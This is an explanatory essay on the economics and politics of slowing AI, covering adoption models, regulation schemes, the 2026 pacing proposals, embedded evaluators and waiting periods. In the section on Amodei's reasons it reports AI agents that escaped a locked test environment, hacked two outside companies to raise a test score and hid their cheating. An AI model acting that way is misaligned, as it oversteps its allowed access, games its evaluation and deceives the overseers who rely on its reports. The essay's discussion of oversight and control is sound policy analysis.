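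The answer changes again if laboratory study, rather than use, reveals harm. Suppose the study would find an existing harm half the time, however many people were using the system. If adoption is irreversible, the total is 0.45 − 0.07*x*, so the regulator should wait, since waiting is worth 0.45 and full use is worth 0.38. If adoption is reversible, the total is 0.45 + 0.2*x*, and full use is best again because the regulator can collect the benefits while the study continues.

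| How people discover the harm | Can they undo adoption? | Best level of use in the first period | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 0.92 |
| Through use | No | 69% | 0.43 |
| Laboratory study | Yes | 100% | 0.65 |
| Laboratory study | No | 0% | 0.45 |

Delay is therefore best only when adoption is hard to undo and study is productive. In this example, waiting is justified only if study would detect a harm, when one exists, more than 37% of the time. People who call for a pause to assess the risks need to explain what they expect researchers to find during it. The scientists at Asilomar did this by listing the evidence they lacked.

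The split between use and study is also too sharp. In the same irreversible case, if the regulator could learn independently from both, it should allow 37% use in the first period, worth 0.49. That is close to Gans's recommendation in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, to run small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

Gans also considers what regulators could do besides changing the speed of adoption. They could invest in reducing the damage, for example through cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs. If harm is found mainly through use and adoption is reversible, such preparation weakens the case for adopting quickly, because finding the harm early prevents less damage. He also suggests funding several designs of AI, so that people have something to switch to if the dominant one proves harmful, much as Collingridge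 recommended keeping technical options open. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans finds that making developers liable for harm often works better than restricting research in advance. Liability works less well when the damage is greater than the developer could pay, as happened with steamboats.

### Which assumption fits which harm

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before people use AI. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot writes a convincing essay, but they can't easily test whether pupils across a country will stop learning to write, because that depends on how teachers, parents and examiners respond.

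AI's harms fall in different places:

| Possible harm | Where people can discover it | How easily they can undo adoption | What the models favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases in court documents | Mostly in use | Fairly easily, since a lawyer can change tools | Early use, with someone checking |
| Pupils learning less | Mostly in use | With difficulty, once schools have reorganised around AI | Use in some schools first |
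| Workers losing their jobs | Mostly in use | Partly, since some may never return to work | Gradual adoption |
| Help with hacking | Largely in testing | Not at all, if the developer publishes the model's weights | Waiting while researchers test it |
| Loss of human control over AI | Partly in testing | Perhaps not at all | Waiting, if testing is informative |

Gans's argument for fast adoption doesn't apply to the last row. In his model, the regulator sees a warning and then decides what to do. If the first clear sign of harm is the catastrophe itself, the regulator has no second period in which to respond. Gans mostly sets such risks aside and concentrates on harms like those earlier information technology caused.

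Slow harms are also a problem for the model. In the model, full use in the first period always reveals the harm by the second, but an effect on children's education might take ten years to appear, however quickly schools adopted the technology. Regulators would learn more from letting some schools start earlier than others and comparing the pupils, as researchers did with phone bans.

### When the company knows more than the regulator

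In both models, the regulator has the same information as everyone else. In practice, an AI company learns about its own system first and may have reasons not to share what it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask which rule would protect society best if the regulator had no idea what the company might learn.

They propose a fixed fee to begin development, no further tax as it proceeds, and a hard limit on how far it can go. They assume that the company always wants to go at least as far as society does. If bad news makes the company want to stop, society would therefore also want it to stop, and a tax that rose with development might make it stop too early. The hard limit protects against what they call "weak optimism", when a company is confident enough to continue but society, with the same information, would not be.

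Gans's numbers can illustrate this. Suppose the benefit is 1 and the damage is 4, but the company would bear only half of it. The company will continue as long as it thinks the chance of harm is below 50%, whereas society should stop above 25%. If tests lower the company's estimate from 45% to 30%, it will carry on, even though the risk is still too high for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a limit, the worst-case loss to society can be unbounded.

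A fixed limit also holds back a company that has excellent evidence of safety, because the regulator can't tell strong optimism from weak. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive quota, which the regulator raises or lowers as its own beliefs change. The company's confidence alone wouldn't change the limit, so the regulator needs experts who can judge the evidence for themselves.

Their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), allows people to learn both by using the technology and by waiting. The quota then becomes a speed limit, which caps how much the technology can grow in each period. Some side effects become visible only when a technology has spread widely and enough time has passed, so the limit has to depend on both the technology's size and the date. The paper also proves that, of all the rules that give society the best worst-case protection, the speed limit is the only one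 a regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) also find that taxes are not enough when the regulator can't observe what developers expect. They recommend deciding for each system whether to release it immediately or test it in a limited trial first, and using the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. This would work better for harms that a small trial can reveal than for harms that appear only once most people are using the system.

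### Slowing automation to protect workers

A society might want to slow a technology even when it already knows what the technology will do. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation*, study workers who lose their jobs to machines. These workers take time to move into new occupations and often can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate, so a government that can't fully support the workers in other ways should slow automation.

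*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI. When many firms automate at once, displaced workers crowd the queue for retraining, and some leave the workforce for good. Firms don't bear these harms, or the fall in wages for people already in the jobs that displaced workers move into. The best pace of automation in the model is therefore slower than the market's. Better retraining raises the best pace, because more people can find new work before they give up.

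The experience of American telephone operators gives some support for this. When a city changed to dial telephones, its older operators were the most likely to stop working altogether. A slower conversion would have let more of them leave when they chose. But AT&T had already taken decades to convert, and slowing a technology also delays cheaper services for everyone else. Where a government can pay displaced workers directly, that may cost less than slowing the technology.

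### Rivals, lobbying and norms

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, leave out rival countries. In their models, one planner sets the pace for a whole economy. If another country goes ahead, waiting may give up the benefits without avoiding the damage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for safety research, and that regulation is hard to apply across borders. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support for the first point. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. An experiment like this can't show how governments would behave, but it gives a reason to doubt that each would stick to the speed that would be best if there were no rivals.

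The models also leave out lobbying. The planner sets the right tax because it knows the likely damage, but in practice a government may get much of that information from the firms that would pay the tax. In the 1920s, American car makers compiled accident figures and used them to blame pedestrians. An adaptive quota gives companies a similar opportunity, since they can argue for a higher limit at every review.

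Both models also leave out the slow development of norms, inspection and professional rules. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn more about the danger over time but don't get better at handling the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption might become optimal if regulation could prevent misuse. Koh and Sanguanmoo explain how to add institution-building to their main model, by giving a harmful technology some chance of becoming safe in each period. That chance would be smaller if the technology were already widely used.

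But institutions don't improve at a steady rate just because time passes, as the long wait for a proper boiler test showed. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) avoids this problem for one kind of preparation by making safety depend on the computing power an AI company devotes to safety research. It also represents a rival country as a deadline after which the leader would lose its lead.

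Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so Gan's main scenario uses forecasters' judgements. In that scenario, the monthly risk of losing control of the most advanced model has to fall to about a 57th of its unprotected level. This takes at least 17 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. The company has 30 months in total, with 18 months of development at full speed and 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, reducing the risk would take more than 34 months, and the company would miss the deadline even if it used all its computing power for safety.

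## The 2026 proposals to slow AI, and the objections

Economists' models usually assume that one planner can set a technology's pace. Nobody has that power over AI, but in 2026 several people and groups proposed ways to slow it or monitor it more closely. They included employees of AI companies, Anthropic's chief executive, state legislators, the White House and two members of Congress. Most wanted some form of pacing, which means slowing the advance of AI capabilities without stopping development.

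The argument for slowing AI has three main premises:

1. AI advances faster than people can write rules and build safeguards for it.
2. Nobody can undo some of the harms that may result.
3. People can use the extra time to make those harms less likely.

It also needs a fourth premise, which its supporters state less often. The slowdown has to gain time without doing more harm than it prevents or giving the lead to somebody more reckless.

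In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei illustrates the first premise with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei writes that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. The premise is true of some rules and not others. American judges took less than seven months to punish lawyers for relying on ChatGPT, because the duty not to mislead a court already existed. No such rule existed for a company whose AI helps to build its next AI.

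### Why Amodei rejected a pause in 2023

In 2023 more than 1,000 scientists and business leaders signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", but the laboratories carried on. The signatories also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, as Bernie Sanders's Senate office recalls in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

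Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong.

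Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than a thousand agents took part, and they tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

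His argument against the 2023 pause is good, but it covers only research on the models themselves. Governments could have used those three years to train independent evaluators, decide who pays them and write rules about what companies must disclose. People were still working on all three in late 2026.

### What each proposal would slow

| Proposal | What it would slow | Who would enforce it | Status in December 2026 |
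|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, 28 July | Nothing yet; development later, if necessary | The US government, working with companies | A request |
| State legislators' statement, 3 September | Development | The companies, with outside verification | A request |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, announced 3 September | Development and release | A new federal agency | Not law |
| Amodei's three steps, 12 September | Development | Evaluators inside companies, then governments | Anthropic has begun the first step |
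| White House Accord, 29 September | Nothing directly | Company boards and outside auditors | Signed by six companies, voluntary |
| Amodei's five principles, 30 November | Development and release | Government agencies and testers they license | Not law; Anthropic has taken some first steps |

None of these proposals deals with how quickly schools, courts or employers adopt the models they can already buy. Slower development of frontier models would give those institutions fewer surprises, but they would still have to write their own rules for the AI they have.

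In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown now. The letter had more than 1,200 signatories a day after publication (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later 1,324 (Willison 2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI backed the effort in a statement saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

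In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) went further, calling on every frontier laboratory to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate the terms together, and outsiders would be able to verify them. The five legislators, from New York, Illinois and California, had sponsored their states' AI safety laws. They appealed to the companies because they expected AI to move faster than governments could, but they said the framework should not replace legislation.

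Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

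The bill's very broad definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some current models already qualify. The pause also has no end date, so Congress could extend it indefinitely without a vote by failing to fund the agency.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

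On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent committee of the board.

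The accord created no legal duties, and a company could follow all four of its layers and still develop AI as fast as it liked. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

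**Amodei's November principles.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable" but that companies need to slow down. He proposes a federal law based on five principles, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
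2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models. The government can block both public releases and internal training or use, through a defined process.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One way to do this is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve future ones.
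5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the fifth principle, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without matching gains in safety and security. The pace of AI development would then depend on progress in safety rather than on a fixed schedule. But regulators would need a reliable measure of safety, which is much harder to produce than a measure of capability.

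### What a waiting period would do

Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the difference as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI laboratories. Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, and Amodei says the period may get longer.

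The effect depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose a company would need 180 days to build its next model with the AI it already has. A new model that doubled the speed of research would cut this to 90 days. With a wait of 60 days, the company does 60 days' worth of the work at the old speed and the remaining 120 days' worth at twice the speed, so it finishes in 120 days. The table compares this with a new model that makes research ten times as fast:

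| Waiting period | Days to the next model if research doubles in speed | Days if research becomes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 18 |
| 14 days | 97 | 31 |
| 60 days | 120 | 72 |
| 90 days | 135 | 99 |

A 14-day wait does little while AI merely doubles the speed of research. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to the Straits Times report. The wait would matter far more if AI began to do nearly all the research, because however fast the model worked, a new generation could hardly arrive sooner than the wait allowed. That makes it a reasonable safeguard against a runaway process but a weak way to slow AI at its present speed. (The calculation treats all the work as something AI can speed up. Training also takes time on computers, so the real savings would be smaller.)

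A waiting period is also hard to enforce from outside. The public can see when a company releases a model, but not whether its engineers have used it to plan the next one, so someone inside the company has to check.

### Embedded evaluators, a new role

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but for a different organisation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators will watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to employees. They can then verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei bases the role on a practice in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

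On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for such evaluations. METR's team started work in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six evaluators company equipment and desks in its offices.

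METR's first findings, published on 5 November, show both what evaluators can do and how far they depend on the company. Reviewing Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then, which suggests that METR did not simply approve what it was shown.

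However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it shows.

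The political communication scholar Dave Karpf expects the arrangement to fail (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He points out that banks have supervisors on site because the government requires it and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He argues that they will depend on the AI companies if the companies pay them well, but will eventually apply for engineering jobs there if somebody else pays them a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn. Karpf compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

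Steamboat inspection had the same weakness until 1852, when Congress stopped boat owners from paying inspectors directly. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but it admits that there is no settled system for funding the work and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's success even if it owns no shares in Anthropic.

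Evaluators aren't yet a profession, because no organisation examines them, licenses them or can bar them from practising. Amodei's second principle would have the government license testing organisations, which would be a start, and his third would prevent a company from dismissing evaluators when it dislikes their findings. Until such a law exists, Karpf is right about the imbalance of power, although METR's published disagreement suggests that voluntary access is better than none.

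### Is adoption slow enough already?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the first premise in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting those products adopted. Methods can improve quickly while adoption remains slow, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, since they first had to redesign their buildings and production around it. If AI follows the same path, society will have time to adapt without a policy to slow it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may develop the technology.

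The objectors have a good case where the harm depends on adoption. A hospital can't rely on an AI doctor until it has bought one, trained its staff and satisfied its insurers. Dial telephones likewise took decades to replace operators. Slowing AI research to protect jobs could therefore be a clumsy way to control adoption, which is already slow.

But slow institutions offer very little protection against harms that begin inside AI companies, though they offer some against harms that arrive through schools and offices. In the July incident, agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers hacked Hugging Face, which would not have been protected by caution about adopting AI. Recursive self-improvement also happens inside AI companies, which adopt their own models before anyone else does.

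Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans raise a different objection to how people frame the debate. In a 2025 article in *Science*, they argue that large AI models are better understood as cultural and social technologies than as intelligent agents. Like print, markets and bureaucracies, the models organise information that people have produced and make it available in a new form. Earlier social technologies needed new institutions to deal with their effects, and on this view AI will too.

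Their argument raises questions that the pacing proposals mostly leave out, such as who gets paid when a model draws on their writing, or how readers can tell where a claim came from. Waiting between models doesn't settle either question. The argument is less helpful about agents that hack other companies. Somebody needs to control a system that can attack over the internet, whether or not the model is truly an agent, and a new institution for handling information would not be enough.

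### Who gains from the rules

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry, or its leading companies, shape regulation to suit themselves. Karpf, who wants much more regulation than Sacks does, similarly argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the government would force rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does.

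The timing of Anthropic's call for a slowdown earlier in the year has added to the suspicion. The company had filed confidentially to go public just days before, according to Scientific American. Skeptics read the call as business strategy, since a company that warns that AI is dangerously powerful is also telling investors that AI is powerful.

Some details of the November plan don't fit this explanation well. According to Parekh, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small start-ups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. A waiting period would also apply first to the company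 with the best model, while its rivals caught up.

Anthropic's voluntary steps also have disadvantages for the company. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors may not have expected the steps to hurt the company much, though one morning's share price is weak evidence of that.

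A company can believe in a rule and also profit from it, as the steamboat owners who asked for licensed engineers may have done. It is therefore more useful to judge each rule by whether it would be worth having if a competitor had proposed it than by its proposer's motives. A requirement to disclose serious incidents easily passes this test. Licensing testers needs more care, because a company that helped write the standards could make its own methods the only acceptable ones.

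### Should companies set the pace at all?

Karpf's main objection is that the AI industry should not control its own speed, however sincere its leaders are. He thinks Amodei means what he says but puts his commercial ambitions first. Karpf adds that the Federal Trade Commission could be much tougher on AI companies under existing law.

This is a strong objection to the White House Accord and to the state legislators' framework, both of which leave the decisions mainly to the companies. A framework that competitors negotiate among themselves could also conflict with competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

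This objection is weaker against the November principles. Amodei writes there that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one company's defection could endanger everybody. He wants government to have the power to block a model. Karpf wrote in September, before that essay, but his question about who drafts the rules still applies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a detailed framework aimed at the federal government, had been available to Congress since June. Legislators with few technical staff may find it easier to edit a company's draft than to write their own.

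Some critics think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz supports several of its parts but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He objects to the company's strategy of staying near the front to set an example, because this also pushes rivals to go faster.

### Rivals who will not slow down

The heads of several AI companies have said they would slow down if others did. In January Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms. These are conditional preferences in the sense of Bicchieri's account of norms, but the executives don't yet expect one another to slow down.

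That makes the race resemble her prisoner's dilemma with a norm added, where everybody slowing and nobody slowing are both stable outcomes. Public promises can help companies move from one to the other, but only if each can see whether the rest have kept them. That need is the best argument for embedded evaluators, even for someone who doubts that they will find many dangers. One person quoted by Scientific American predicted that Elon Musk would never slow down, but Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. A favourable response is easy to give, though, and the accord has six signatories but no speed limit, so signing it doesn't show that any of them would accept one.

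Competition between countries is harder to manage. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's position in early October, after a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping. The two governments do plan a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei proposes slowing American companies while holding China back in other ways. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting American data centres remotely, protect model weights from theft, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model.

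Parekh reports him as saying that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, which leaves little room for delay. Anthropic's six-week delay alone is 12% to 23% of that lead. In the earlier example, where AI doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait adds 45 days to each generation of models. Over four generations, these delays would use up a six-month lead if China didn't slow down too.

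Yet in September Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research. The United States' lead alone isn't long enough to allow that. Export controls would have to lengthen it, or China would have to slow down too. Chinese developers might slow down somewhat even without an agreement, because those who learn from American models would have less to learn from. Nobody knows how large that effect would be.

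The strength of this objection also depends on what people fear. Falling behind is a serious risk if the danger is that China will use powerful AI against other countries. But winning the race gives little protection if the danger is that nobody can control the AI, and China's government has its own reasons to avoid losing control. Supporters of pacing can therefore appeal to China's interests in negotiations, rather than only asking it to stay behind.

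### The cost of delay

Slowing AI could also delay cures and higher incomes. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay could mean a year of deaths that AI would have prevented.

Supporters of delay can answer with a simple calculation. Suppose advanced AI would bring the same benefit every year for 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. A one-year delay gives up 2% of the benefit, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points, even before counting the people the catastrophe would kill. Someone who thinks the total risk is below 2% should reject the delay, while someone who thinks it is 20%, and that a year of safety research would cut it by a quarter, should accept.

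The calculation makes delay look better than it is, because people who are ill now would bear the harm while others got most of the benefit. But it also overstates that harm, because doctors and scientists could still use the models that already exist. Slower development of new models could even give hospitals more time to put existing ones to good use. Delay would do the most harm if the important cures depend on abilities that only the next few models will have.

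### Whether anyone would use the time

Slowing AI is worthwhile only if people use the time gained. Parliament, for example, did little with the years it gained from the Red Flag Act. Amodei says that pacing must not become "an empty exercise". Noahpinion, introducing a series on pacing by the Institute for Progress, mentions better security around biological laboratories and better alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) as possible uses of the time.

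Anthropic has at least reported how it used the first few weeks. It moved staff to security and monitoring and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is real work, but the figure doesn't distinguish serious weaknesses from trivial ones, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it.

Anthropic also has not published a test for ending the delay. It will wait beyond January if it is "not satisfied" with its progress, so the people who decide when to sell the model will also decide when the delay ends. The state legislators want companies to hold back until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability, but they do not say who would demonstrate this or how. Supporters of a slowdown would have a better answer to this objection if they named in advance the experiments they wanted to finish and the results that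 would justify going ahead.

### Public opinion and the next Congress

Most Americans favour caution on AI when pollsters ask in general terms. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules.

The survey question asked about safety and data security together, so someone worried mainly about stolen passwords would have chosen the same answer as someone worried about human extinction. It also presented slower development as a side effect of rules, and didn't mention China, jobs or medical research. The result shows broad support for regulation even if it slows development somewhat, but it doesn't show how many people would support a 90-day wait, let alone Sanders and Casar's pause. The survey also came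 before the incidents of 2026.

The public policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy told Stanton that voters in the November 2026 elections had signalled that they were "unhappy about AI". Politicians seem to have noticed. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI "a top priority". Casar has said that one of his top priorities will be a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement.

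Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, thinks a bipartisan law is possible but unlikely. Parthasarathy is more hopeful, because she believes Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.
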